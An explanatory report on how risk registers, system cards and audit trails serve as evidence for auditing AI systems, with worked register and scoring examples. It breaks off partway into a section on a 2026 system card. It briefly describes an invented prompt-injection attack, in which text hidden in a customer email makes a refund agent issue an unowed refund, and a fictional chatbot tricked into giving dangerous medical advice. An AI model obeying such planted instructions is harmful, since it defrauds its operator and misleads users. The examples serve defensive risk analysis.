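# Risk registers and system cards as audit trails for AI systems

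## Risk registers, system cards and audit trails defined

A risk register is an organisation's running list of the risks it has identified, with a score, an owner, controls and a decision for each. A system card describes one AI system, including its parts, its intended use, the tests its developer ran and the limits those tests revealed. An audit trail is a record that lets someone who was not there at the time, such as an auditor, an official or a court, work out what an organisation knew, what it decided and on what evidence. Registers and cards can both help with this, although organisations keep registers mainly to manage their own work and developers publish cards mainly to inform users and the public.

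### Audits and evidence

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines an audit as a structured assessment of whether an organisation's present or past behaviour is consistent with the principles, regulations or norms that apply to it. The report examines how AI developers can support their claims to people who have no reason to take their word. Audits of past behaviour depend heavily on documents, because an auditor who arrives in October to examine a release decision made in March has only records and people's memories to go on.

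Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. Contracted auditors come from an outside firm, which the organisation usually pays. Regulatory auditors act for a body with government powers to police and punish. Brundage and colleagues also counted audits within a government that involve several agencies, and a hybrid in which a company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

The choice affects both what auditors can see and how far other people believe them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, notes that a company may draw on insider access but has a stake in the result, while independent assessors often lack the access they would need to judge a risk. It therefore defines a frontier AI audit as one carried out by a third party with deep access to non-public information. However, Bengio, Clare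 and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that no standardised external audits existed of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks, the published rules under which developers assess and limit severe risks. A 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies who may audit and certify an organisation's management of AI, but according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), it governs the auditor's impartiality and contains nothing on the evidence.

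*Frontier AI Auditing* divides the work of an audit into verification, which means confirming whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company. Suppose a developer claims in a system card that it tested a model for its usefulness in cyberattacks before release. A dated test log may be enough to verify that the tests took place, and when. Judging whether the tests were hard enough to reveal the danger requires evaluation, which needs more evidence than the log.

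Evidence here means a stored result, log, approval or file that supports a claim, such as a test log that supports a sentence in a system card. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists what an assessor would look at to judge accountability: charts that assign a role to named parties at each stage of the system's life, tamper-evident operation logs and signs that somebody reviews them, documents under version control, and a channel through which users can contest an outcome. Little of this is specific to AI, and an assessor of a bank or a chemical plant would look for much the same.

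An auditor can also find good evidence for every claim in a document and still miss something important that the document leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the completeness problem: at high levels of assurance, the hard part is confirming that a company has disclosed all its relevant systems, training runs and governance processes. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor takes more of the company's account on trust, while the higher levels aim for enough confidence to rule out deception as well as error. The problem is acute for risk registers because nothing in a register shows the reader that a risk was never entered.

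### The audit trail

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues defined an audit trail as "a traceable log of steps in system operation", which might also cover design and testing. They wrote that AI developers kept no traceable logs of problem definition, design, development or operation, so nobody could hold them accountable for what they later claimed about a system.

Audit trails for AI have precedents in other industries. Commercial aircraft carry flight data recorders, which capture several types of data every second. IEC 61508, a basic functional safety standard that nuclear power and other industries rely on, belongs to a family of standards that specify required trails in detail. Engineers working to such a standard must link each system-wide safety requirement to a software requirement, that requirement to a design, and the design to the tests that verify it. An investigator can then trace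 a failed part back to the requirement it was supposed to meet, or start from a requirement and check whether anyone tested it.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that much of the raw material for an AI audit trail already existed in 2020. Developers could produce histories of code changes, logs of training runs and records of every model output, but no standard specified which of these to keep or how to link them. They recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI and publish them free of charge. They expected trade-offs between efficiency, completeness and protection against tampering.

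Six years later, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail more strictly, as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with the decisions of the people in charge. Tamper-evident means that later alterations can be detected. The larger change is that the trail also records approvals, waivers and conditions on use, with the reasons for them, beside the training run or software update they concern. Tools that track machine-learning experiments already record settings, datasets and scores well, but they often leave out who approved a change and why.

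In one scenario from the same paper, a bank adapts a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's guidance and then learned from the bank's underwriters that the product did not suit the customer's income. The bank's risk team needs to know which version of the model was serving that customer, which prompt templates (the standing instructions around each question) and settings were active, who approved the release, and whether anyone made an emergency fix in between and on whose authority. Ojewale and colleagues argue that in many current deployments these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration files and email threads. In a second scenario, an assistant drafts doctors' visit notes, and a patient-safety office later notices delays in following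 up abnormal test results. Reviewers there also need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with almost no edits, and what risk assessment accompanied the expansion from a few early users to many. Both scenarios are illustrations rather than reported incidents, but the missing facts are specific enough to test any documentation against.

The bank did not build the underlying model, which complicates its audit trail. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the bank record which model and version it chose, through which channel, and any model card or system card it relied on when choosing. The supplier's card then becomes evidence in the bank's trail. By their definition, though, a card is not itself an audit trail. They call cards "curated and static" because someone compiles them, often by hand, to summarise the state of a model or system at one release.

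### Where the two documents came from

Risk registers are much older than their use in AI, and no founding paper introduced them to the field. They came from project management and industrial safety, where managers listed what might delay a project, engineers listed the hazards of a plant, and both reviewed their lists periodically. Bengio and colleagues note that registers are relatively common in many industries, including cybersecurity, and that organisations sometimes keep one to satisfy a regulator. The AI field has mostly adopted the practice unchanged. For instance, the UK's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, applies the risk process from the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on managing risk, to AI in the public sector, and includes a workbook for recording risks.

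*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages. Mitchell and colleagues were responding to a series of failures discovered only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Electronics makers supplied datasheets with their components, but nothing comparable existed for models. Each card would list the model's intended uses and give its test results by group and by combination of groups, so that good average performance could not hide poor performance on, say, older women. The paper includes two example cards, one for a model that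 detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

The cards were also meant for policymakers and people harmed by a model, but the developer decided what went in them. The proposal explicitly does not require companies to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, and it allows them to disclose less than university groups. This matters if the cards are later used in an audit, because the developer being audited will have chosen what they contain.

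In February 2022 Meta extended the idea from the model to the product around it. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) illustrates the reason with an image classifier that may help flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another, though its model card would be identical in both. Meta's pilot card covered how Instagram ranks posts in the feed. In the accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, the card opens with a diagram of the system's components, links to a model card for each model, and takes an example input through the system step by step. The designers made the cards largely by hand and warned that the cards would go out of date as engineers retrained or replaced the models. One remedy they considered was a time stamp showing when someone last updated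 the card. They also warned that too much detail could help an attacker.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, shifted the meaning of the term. Developers of large models now mostly use it for a report that accompanies a new release and covers the dangerous behaviour they tested for and the safeguards they added. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* reflects this looser usage, and adds that companies often call the same kind of report a "model card". An essay from the AI Research Center, *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as a system made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them. The card specified that its main evaluations covered particular models within the system, but a reader could easily mistake the results for those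 of the whole product.

Cards have lacked a fixed format since the early voluntary ones. *AI System Disclosures*, a page from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found that they varied widely in breadth and depth. The card for Google's PaLM 2 model, for example, had sections on intended uses and known limitations but little on training data. Google had released no card for Bard, the chat service it ran on that model.

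### Registers, cards and logs side by side

A risk register is normally internal, has one row per risk, and changes whenever somebody reviews a risk. A system card is usually public, covers one system or release, and stays the same until the developer revises it. Both differ from a runtime log, which software writes while the system operates, with one entry per event and no human judgement about what to include.

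The three records would hold different information about the bank's mortgage assistant. The runtime log might show that at 14:02 on 3 March the assistant, running version 12, recommended a certain product to a certain customer. The system card would contain the bank's statement that the assistant explains products and does not make lending decisions, along with the results of tests on typical questions. The risk register might list the risk "recommends an unsuitable product", with the head of digital mortgages as owner, a filter on the assistant's answers as the control, and a note that she accepted the remaining risk in January. The investigator needs all three records. The log alone would not show who accepted the risk, and the register alone would not show whether the filter was on in March.

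Lawmakers have gone further in making logs automatic than any other part of the audit trail. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act passage under which high-risk systems should record events in logs throughout their lifetime. The Act does not require those logs to be tamper-evident, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes, so they are weaker evidence in a dispute with the company that holds them.

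### What "lightweight" means

Registers and cards are less detailed than two other kinds of document. One is the technical file, the full dossier on a system that a regulator or assessor can request. Under the same passage of the AI Act, it covers the system's algorithms, data, training, testing, validation and risk management, and the provider must keep it up to date. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) offers a checklist, built largely on such files, for deciding whether evidence about one system still holds for another. The checklist requires details few of which would fit in a card of one or two pages, including the declared purpose and excluded uses, the target population, any assumptions about sensors, response times or human oversight, the exact definition of each metric, the test data, and the thresholds for passing.

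The other is the safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. The writer has to state a conclusion and connect it to the evidence. Safety engineers use notations such as Claims-Arguments-Evidence, in which every claim needs an argument and every argument needs support, so gaps in the reasoning are visible. Registers and cards have no such structure. A register may list forty risks, each with a sensible control, but that does not amount to an argument that the controls together are enough.

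| Document | What it covers | Who makes it, and for whom | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | One row per risk | Staff, for their own managers | At each review |
| System card | One system or release | The developer, usually for the public | At release, sometimes in a later revision |
| Runtime log | One entry per event | Software, for engineers and investigators | Continually, during operation |
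| Technical file | One system in full | The provider, for regulators and assessors | Throughout the system's life |
| Safety case | One argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting | The developer, for whoever must approve the system | When the system or its setting changes |

A document is lightweight when the team can fill it in largely from work it does anyway, such as test runs, code reviews and release approvals, without having to build an overall argument. Even a long document can be lightweight, and some system cards now run to hundreds of pages. Lightweight documents are easy enough to keep current, but readers have to work out the overall argument themselves.

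An auditor may be able to reconstruct a decision from a risk register or system card without being able to check it. If the row about unsuitable mortgage products has a date, a name and a reason, she can reconstruct the bank's January decision from that row alone. To check the decision, she also needs the test results that the head of digital mortgages had at the time, and some assurance that nobody rewrote them after the complaint came in.

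## What a risk register records

The bank's row on unsuitable mortgage products had an owner, a control and a date of acceptance. An auditor needs more fields to follow a decision from start to finish. Organisations choose their own fields, but fifteen cover nearly everything the main guidance recommends recording.

In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can take actions as well as write replies. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Somebody hides an instruction in an email, perhaps in white text beneath an ordinary complaint. The agent follows the instruction as if it came from the retailer and issues a refund that nobody is owed. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. The retailer's row in the risk register might look like this:

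| Field | Entry | The auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CS-017 | Which risk do the logs, tickets and emails refer to? |
| System and version | Refund agent 2.3 | Did the entry apply to the software running that day? |
| Cause | The agent reads text from strangers and cannot reliably tell it from the retailer's instructions | Where does the risk come from? |
| Event | Text planted in an email triggers a false refund | What did the company expect to go wrong? |
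| Consequence | Loss of money; delays for honest customers while staff investigate | Who would be harmed, and how? |
| Likelihood | 4 out of 5 | How often did the company expect it? |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 | How bad did the company think it would be? |
| Inherent score | 4 × 4 = 16 | How serious was the risk with nothing done? |
| Controls | Cap of £20,000 a day on the agent's refunds; staff approval of any refund above £50; release test with planted instructions | What did the company do about it? |
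| Residual score | 2 × 3 = 6 | How much risk did it knowingly leave? |
| Treatment | Reduce, then accept the remainder | What did it decide? |
| Owner | Director of customer operations | Who answers for the decision? |
| Evidence | Exported cap setting, approval log, test results for version 2.3 | What supports the entry? |
| Status | Open; controls running; remainder accepted 14 September 2026 | Were the controls in place or only planned? |
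| Review date | 14 December 2026, or at any change of model | When did somebody have to look again? |

### Cause, event and consequence

People often write a risk as a single phrase, such as "prompt injection". That phrase names a cause but not the event or the consequence, so two people can score the same row while imagining different accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates the three, using the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A risk source is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances, and it may have several causes and consequences. A consequence is an outcome that affects the organisation's objectives.

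Recording the cause separately from the event shows when one row should be two. Planted text could make an agent issue an improper refund or reveal another customer's address. The cause is the same, but a cap on refunds does nothing to protect an address, so each event needs its own row and controls.

The identifier and version matter in a dispute because they show which system was assessed. If the retailer moves from version 2.3 to version 2.4 and changes the underlying model, the test results for 2.3 no longer show how the running system behaves. An auditor who finds only "refund agent" in the row cannot tell which version was assessed.

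### Scores and controls

Registers usually score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The scores mean little without a scale that defines each number, and the scale here is invented for the retailer.

| Score | Likelihood: chance of at least one successful attack in a year | Impact: loss from one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below £1,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 50% | £10,000 to £100,000 |
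| 4 | 50% to 90% | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Above 90% | Above £1 million |

The inherent score describes the risk with no controls. An attacker needs only an email address and, after finding wording that works, can send it from hundreds of accounts over a weekend. The retailer therefore rates likelihood and impact at 4 each and multiplies them to get 16.

The daily cap limits the loss from an attack that goes unnoticed for two days to £40,000, which falls in band 3. The approval rule forces the attacker to keep each refund at £50 or less, so reaching the cap takes 400 refunds a day, which somebody may well notice. The release test reduces the likelihood. Before each release, engineers send the agent a set of emails with planted instructions and hold the release back if any of them produces a refund. Based on these three controls, the retailer lowers the likelihood to 2 and the impact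 to 3, giving a residual score of 6.

An auditor should not give all of the controls the same credit. The payment system enforces the cap whatever the model does. The release test covers only the attacks that its writers thought of, and attackers will try others. Ziosi and colleagues point out that practitioners in older industries can say from years of operating experience how well a control works, whereas many AI controls are recent and some have no sustained record of real use. Suppose the retailer lets owners accept a residual score of 8 or less. If the test had no effect, the likelihood would stay at 4 and the residual score would be 4 × 3 = 12, too high for the director to accept, so her decision depends on the test, the control with the weakest evidence.

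Some developers of the most capable models record marginal risk instead of inherent and residual risk. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with their model and the risk under some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, the developer's own previous model, a competitor's model, or an earlier state of the world. If each company compares its new model with a competitor's latest model, the total risk can climb while every entry shows a small increase. A register that uses marginal scores therefore needs a column for the baseline.

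### Treatment, owner and review

Organisations can respond to a risk in four ways. The retailer could avoid it by no longer letting the agent issue refunds, reduce it with controls, share it by buying insurance against fraud, or accept it and do nothing more. Most real rows combine two of these, as this one does. Ziosi and colleagues do not count sharing or acceptance as risk mitigation, because neither lowers the chance or the size of the harm. Insurance would repay the retailer but would not help the honest customers whose refunds were delayed.

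An auditor also needs to know which options the company rejected. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document the options they considered and the reasons for their choices. It recommends publishing much of this in documents such as system cards, but accepts that a developer may withhold details of security weaknesses, especially if auditors can still see them. The retailer's row gives no reason for keeping the agent's refund power when a human could approve every refund.

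*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety frameworks, offers a standard for the owner field. One of its criteria is that every key risk has a clearly defined owner. Ideally, a company's framework specifies the ultimate owner of each risk, and at a minimum it establishes that responsible executives own them. The executive who runs the risk management process should not own any of these risks, because the process would then lose its independence. At the retailer, the head of risk therefore keeps the register, and the director of customer operations owns CS-017.

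The status field shows whether a control works today or has only been promised. The review date gives the auditor a deadline, but "at any change of model" is the more useful half of the entry, because a supplier can replace a model well before December. The evidence field should point to stored files, since an auditor can't verify a sentence such as "tested before release" by itself. A build system can fill in some of these fields automatically, but a person still has to decide how to treat the risk.

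### What the standards ask for

Most of the requirements behind these columns come from two documents. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A NIST table matches each item in the AI RMF with clauses in the final draft of the ISO standard. The pairs most relevant to a register are listed below.

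| Register content | NIST AI RMF | Paired clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and impact | Map 5.1: document the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact | 6.1.2 AI risk assessment |
| Priority | Manage 1.2: rank risks for treatment by impact, likelihood and available resources | 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 AI risk treatment |
| Treatment | Manage 1.3: plan and document responses to high-priority risks | 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 |
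| Controls | Map 4.2: identify and document internal controls, including those on third-party components | Guidance on technical documentation and suppliers |
| Residual risk | Manage 1.4: document the risk left to buyers and end users | Guidance on technical documentation and impact assessments |
| Owner | Govern 2.1: document roles and responsibilities | 5.3 Roles, responsibilities and authorities |
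| Review date | Govern 1.5: plan periodic review and decide how often | 8.2 AI risk assessment and 8.3 AI risk treatment |

Risk assessment and risk treatment each appear twice in the ISO standard, in the planning clauses (6.1.2 and 6.1.3) and in the operation clauses (8.2 and 8.3). A company that assessed its risks once, before launch, would have covered only the planning clauses.

None of the items in NIST's framework mentions a risk register. They call for the information but don't specify its form, so a company could spread it over several documents. A register keeps the information about each risk in one row, which saves an auditor from matching a likelihood in one file with a control in another.

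NIST's Measure 1.1 also calls on organisations to document risks that they will not or cannot measure, and Measure 3.2 covers ways of tracking them. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a priority for developers of general-purpose models, and give wrongly specified objectives as an example of such a risk. In a register, the likelihood and impact columns for these risks would be blank, with a note explaining why, which is better evidence than a guessed score but makes the entries harder to sort.

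Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also record the scope of the search for risks, the assumptions staff made, the method they used, and a versioned history of changes, so that it is traceable and auditable. If the retailer looked only at email, an auditor who knows this will ask what happened when the agent also began to answer web chat. An assumption might be that every refund passes through the payment system that enforces the cap. If a later update let the agent issue store credit by another route, the row would be wrong even though nobody had edited it.

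An auditor who knows how a team identified its risks has some indication of where to look for missing rows, but still cannot be sure the register is complete. One of ISO's risk techniques is the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. For the retailer's refunds, "more" leads to CS-017, and "no" leads to the risk that the agent refuses refunds customers are owed. A team that drew its list from public databases of AI incidents would probably find the frauds and overlook the refusals, since the databases depend on voluntary reports and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, may over-represent the events that get the most public attention.

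A risk register's change history matters most for the scores. If someone lowered the likelihood of risk CS-017 from 4 to 2 the day before release, and the stored test results are dated a week after that change, an auditor can see from the history that the score was lowered before those results existed. She could not see this from the current row alone.

### Deciding what belongs in the register

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out a rule for what counts as an entry. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework covers AI agents. Every risk in the register must have three parts:

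- an element of the system that it comes from, which can be a component (the language model, its tools, its instructions or its memory), a feature of the design such as access controls, or a capability such as running code or making payments;
- a failure mode, of which there are three: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions;
- at least one hazard from a list of nine, which range from data breaches to misinformation.

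Khoo and colleagues give "overwhelming the database with poor, inefficient, or repeated queries" as an example of a valid entry. The element is the agent's capability to manage files and data, the failure mode is a failure of the agent, and the hazards are to the application and the infrastructure. They reject the combination of a tool malfunction with the instructions component. Instructions are text that defines the agent's role, and it is hard to see how a tool malfunction would apply to them. Mechanically combining the lists of elements, failure modes and hazards produces many such pairs, so Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to use their judgement and suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases.

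That filter keeps a register short and its rows defensible, but it excludes anything that has not happened yet or that nobody has studied. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying events with no historical precedent among the field's unsolved problems. A company could reasonably apply the filter to an office assistant, but it would be a poor rule for a system with new and dangerous capabilities.

The refund risk passes, with the capability to carry out business transactions as its element, manipulation by an outsider as its failure mode, and fraud as its hazard. However, the framework's draft register of 46 risks splits it into RISK-044, which covers prompt injection through malicious files or data, and RISK-032, which covers unauthorised business transactions. Each looks milder alone, because an agent that reads hostile emails but cannot pay anybody can cause little loss, and an agent that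 can pay but reads only the retailer's own text is hard to attack. Khoo and colleagues recognise the problem and list risks from interacting capabilities among those that commonly remain after controls. The retailer's single row is the better entry because it includes both capabilities in the event.

The framework links each risk to suggested controls at three levels of priority. Controls for transactions include explicit confirmation by the user, a second confirmation through another channel when there are signs of fraud, and limiting the agent to proposing transactions that separate software executes. One control for risks from the language model itself is to review the model's system card. Khoo and colleagues place this control at the lowest level, which is recommended for high-risk systems.

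Khoo and colleagues apply the register to two hypothetical agents. The first searches the web and writes research reports. Of the 38 risks that could apply to it, 10 passed the company's cut-offs of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these led to 17 controls. The second writes and deploys simple web apps for people who cannot code. Of its 48 applicable risks, 25 passed cut-offs of 3 for both impact and likelihood. Both are demonstrations on paper, and Khoo and colleagues state that the framework has not been empirically evaluated.

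The demonstration also shows why identifiers should be stable. The 10 risks listed for the research agent include RISK-053 and RISK-054, but the draft register in the same paper stops at RISK-046. The list also includes RISK-009, which the appendix scores 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood and marks as not relevant. The second agent has more applicable risks than the register has rows. Somebody probably renumbered the register between drafts. This is a small slip in a research paper, but an auditor who found the same mismatch in a company's records could not tell which risks the controls were for.

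### How multiplied scores misrank risks

Multiplying two scores produces a number that looks like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues, citing Cox (2008) among others, warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate money.

Comparing two risks shows how a ranking can go wrong. In this example, probability and loss each run from 0 to 1, where a loss of 1 is the worst the company considers. Each scale has five equal bins, so 0 to 0.2 scores 1, 0.2 to 0.4 scores 2, and so on.

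| | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.21 | 0.81 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.17 |
| Risk B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.35 |

Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss. Risk B has twice the expected loss of risk A but a lower score, so a company that worked down its register from the top would deal with A first.

Risk scores round the underlying probabilities and losses. A likelihood score of *i* covers probabilities from (*i* − 1)/5 to *i*/5, and an impact score of *j* covers losses from (*j* − 1)/5 to *j*/5. The expected loss can lie anywhere between (*i* − 1)(*j* − 1)/25 and *ij*/25, but the product *ij* reflects only the upper end of that range. A score of 10 from 2 × 5 covers expected losses from 0.16 to 0.40, and a score of 9 from 3 × 3 covers 0.16 to 0.36. These ranges are almost the same, so the order of the two scores carries almost no information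 about which expected loss is larger.

Multiplying likelihood and impact scores works better when the bins are equal. The retailer's impact bands grow tenfold at each step because one scale has to cover both £500 and £5 million. If the likelihood bands grew tenfold too, expected loss would depend on the sum of the two scores, not their product. A risk scored 1 × 5 would then have about ten times the expected loss of one scored 2 × 3 but rank below it in the register, with 5 points against 6. The register would underrate rare disasters most, because a likelihood score of 1 keeps the product low however large the loss.

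Separate cut-offs for impact and likelihood, as in the Singapore framework, avoid multiplying the two scores but can still exempt a catastrophic risk from explicit controls. With cut-offs of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, a risk that scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood needs explicit controls, while a catastrophic risk that scores 5 and 3 does not.

### Estimates, or scores only for sorting

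A risk register could replace scores with estimates in real units, as older safety-critical industries do. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An auditor can compare an estimate with limits like these, but not a score such as 6.

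AI developers have much less data to estimate from. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Murray and colleagues in 2025, that breaks a harmful scenario into steps and estimates each step without AI. It then uses test results to approximate the difference AI makes and combines the estimates statistically. Researchers have used it to build nine models of cybersecurity risk. Fraud and cyberattacks leave records of past losses, but loss of control over an AI system has no such history, and any clear estimate of discrimination is difficult. A figure of 0.3% for either would be as falsely precise as a score.

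The other reply is to keep the scores but use them only to sort work. Bengio and colleagues describe the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, as a visual tool for prioritising, and do not treat its output as a measurement. With equal bins, this is defensible if the sorting is coarse. A score of 16 means an expected loss of at least 0.36, and a score of 9 or less means at most 0.36, so putting the 16s ahead of the 9s is safe. Putting the 10s ahead of the 9s is arbitrary. The 1 × 5 risks need a separate look wherever they rank, especially if a single loss could close the company, because that can be true even when the expected loss is small.

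For most registers the second reply is the practical one, with estimates added for rows where money, safety or a release decision depends on the answer. CS-017 is such a row, and the retailer has enough data on its refunds to attempt an estimate. If the yearly chance of an attack is 70% and its cost without controls is £300,000, both within band 4, the expected loss is £210,000 a year. With the cap and the approval rule, the cost falls to perhaps £30,000 and the expected loss to £21,000. If the release test also reduces the chance to 5%, the expected loss is £1,500.

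The cap and the approval rule remove nine-tenths of the expected loss but lower the score only from 16 to 12, because the score does not show how wide the bands are. The estimate also helps the auditor question the release test. The director accepted the risk as though it cost £1,500 a year, but it costs £21,000 if the test does not work. The auditor can ask how many planted emails the engineers tried, who wrote them, and whether anyone outside the team has tried to beat the agent since.

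## What a system card records

The retailer did not build the language model inside its refund agent, so part of the evidence for CS-017 has to come from the model's developer. The obvious source is the developer's system card. Its contents depend on what the developer thinks a card is for, and published designs for system cards differ on this.

### Three designs

Meta's cards explain how a system works, and Procope and colleagues count its use of protected information as part of that explanation. Meta wanted both ordinary users and experts to understand the cards, but acknowledged that simplifying is risky because adding or deleting a single word can make a technical explanation wrong. In 2023 it released 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), they cover how each system ranks content, some of the predictions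 behind the ranking, and the controls that users can adjust. The list on Meta's *System cards* page now also includes systems that generate text and images. Users can confirm in the Instagram app that a control exists, but they cannot confirm that the listed predictions are the ones that matter most.

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the same name for a very different document, the scorecard that results from an audit. The paper covers systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as whether to grant credit or to release a defendant before trial. Internal or external auditors assess the system against 56 criteria arranged in a grid. The rows are data, model, code and the system as a whole. The columns are development (mostly records of how the team built it), assessment (how good the parts are), mitigation (what reduces the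 faults) and assurance (what guarantees cover its use). Each criterion gets a pass or fail, or a grade from poor to excellent. The finished card shows four concentric circles, one per column, with an arc for each criterion coloured from red (worst) to green (best).

Some of the criteria are strict. A system that no human can overrule fails on human oversight, even if its decisions are trivial. The operator must have remedies ready for people the system harms, even when nobody was negligent. Other criteria mainly require that a document exists, so a neat but inaccurate description of the data could still get a green arc.

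Gursoy and Kakadiaris drew the criteria from the literature and revised them with an advisory board from academia, industry and government. They left the grading guidelines, the audit procedures and the first cards for real systems to later work. They accept that the grades will depend heavily on the auditor, because many of the criteria concern documents, which cannot be reduced to numbers. The card shows the colours without the evidence for them.

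The design closest to a risk register comes from Red Hat, a software company. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, borrowed from the way security engineers handle software flaws, where each publicly known flaw gets a CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Their Hazard-Aware System Card has three essential parts:

- a blueprint of the system, with its architecture, data flows, model versions, sources of data and intended scope;
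- an analysis of hazards, which lists the potential harms the developer found before release, a probability for each and the guardrail against it;
- a list of the security flaws and safety hazards that the developer has fixed in the current version.

Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, where ASH stands for AI Safety Hazard. No central body assigns these numbers, so each developer would number its own hazards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion, but they think it is better than having no identifiers.

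The probability in the hazard analysis is the chance that the hazard occurs given an input. It leaves out impact, which depends on where the buyer uses the system, so the buyer has to supply both the impact and the number of inputs. If a hazard has probability *p* per input and the system receives *n* independent inputs, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in 10,000 and 10,000 inputs, that chance is 63%, so a hazard that looks negligible on the card can be more likely than not to occur when the system receives many inputs. The formula suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker searches for inputs that work, and a probability measured on ordinary traffic will understate the attacker's chance of success.

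Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the card with a fictional health chatbot. Users discover they can get plausible but dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, makes a separate safety-check model more sensitive to celebrity names, and adds an instruction to the chatbot. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with a history entry that lists the hazard, the change and the affected parts. An auditor could reconstruct the fix from this entry but could not open the incident report, because the link to it is internal. The entry gives no probability for the hazard before or after the fix, and the history jumps from version 1.0 to 1.2.

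| Design | Who fills it in | Main entries | What an outside reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The developer | Components, how they interact, use of data | Whether the user controls exist |
| Gursoy and Kakadiaris | Auditors | Grades on 56 criteria | Little, without the auditors' file |
| Sidhpurwala and colleagues | The developer, largely through its build software | Hazards, probabilities, guardrails, fixes | Whether a listed fix works, by trying the hazard on the new version |

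### The GPT-6 Astra card, part by part

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with its flagship model on 3 September. The card follows none of these designs closely. Some parts contain only claims, while others also give the method behind a claim, a number or a decision.

| Part | What it gives | What an outside reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of safety findings | Claims, one with figures | Whether the rest of the card supports them |
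| Training data | Claims | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Claims and decisions, without dates | Nothing, without internal records |
| Safety and robustness tests | Methods and numbers | The arithmetic, and scores on public tests |
| Alignment | Methods, numbers, sample cases, outside testers' findings | The uncertainty in the numbers, and the findings with the testers |
| Risk levels | Thresholds, scores and decisions | Whether the scores lead to the decisions |

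The section on training data is the least detailed. OpenAI states that it trained Astra on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, and then explains in general terms how such models learn to reason. It doesn't give the datasets' names, sizes or dates. Gursoy and Kakadiaris devote 14 of their 56 criteria to data, but an auditor would find almost nothing in this section to grade against them.

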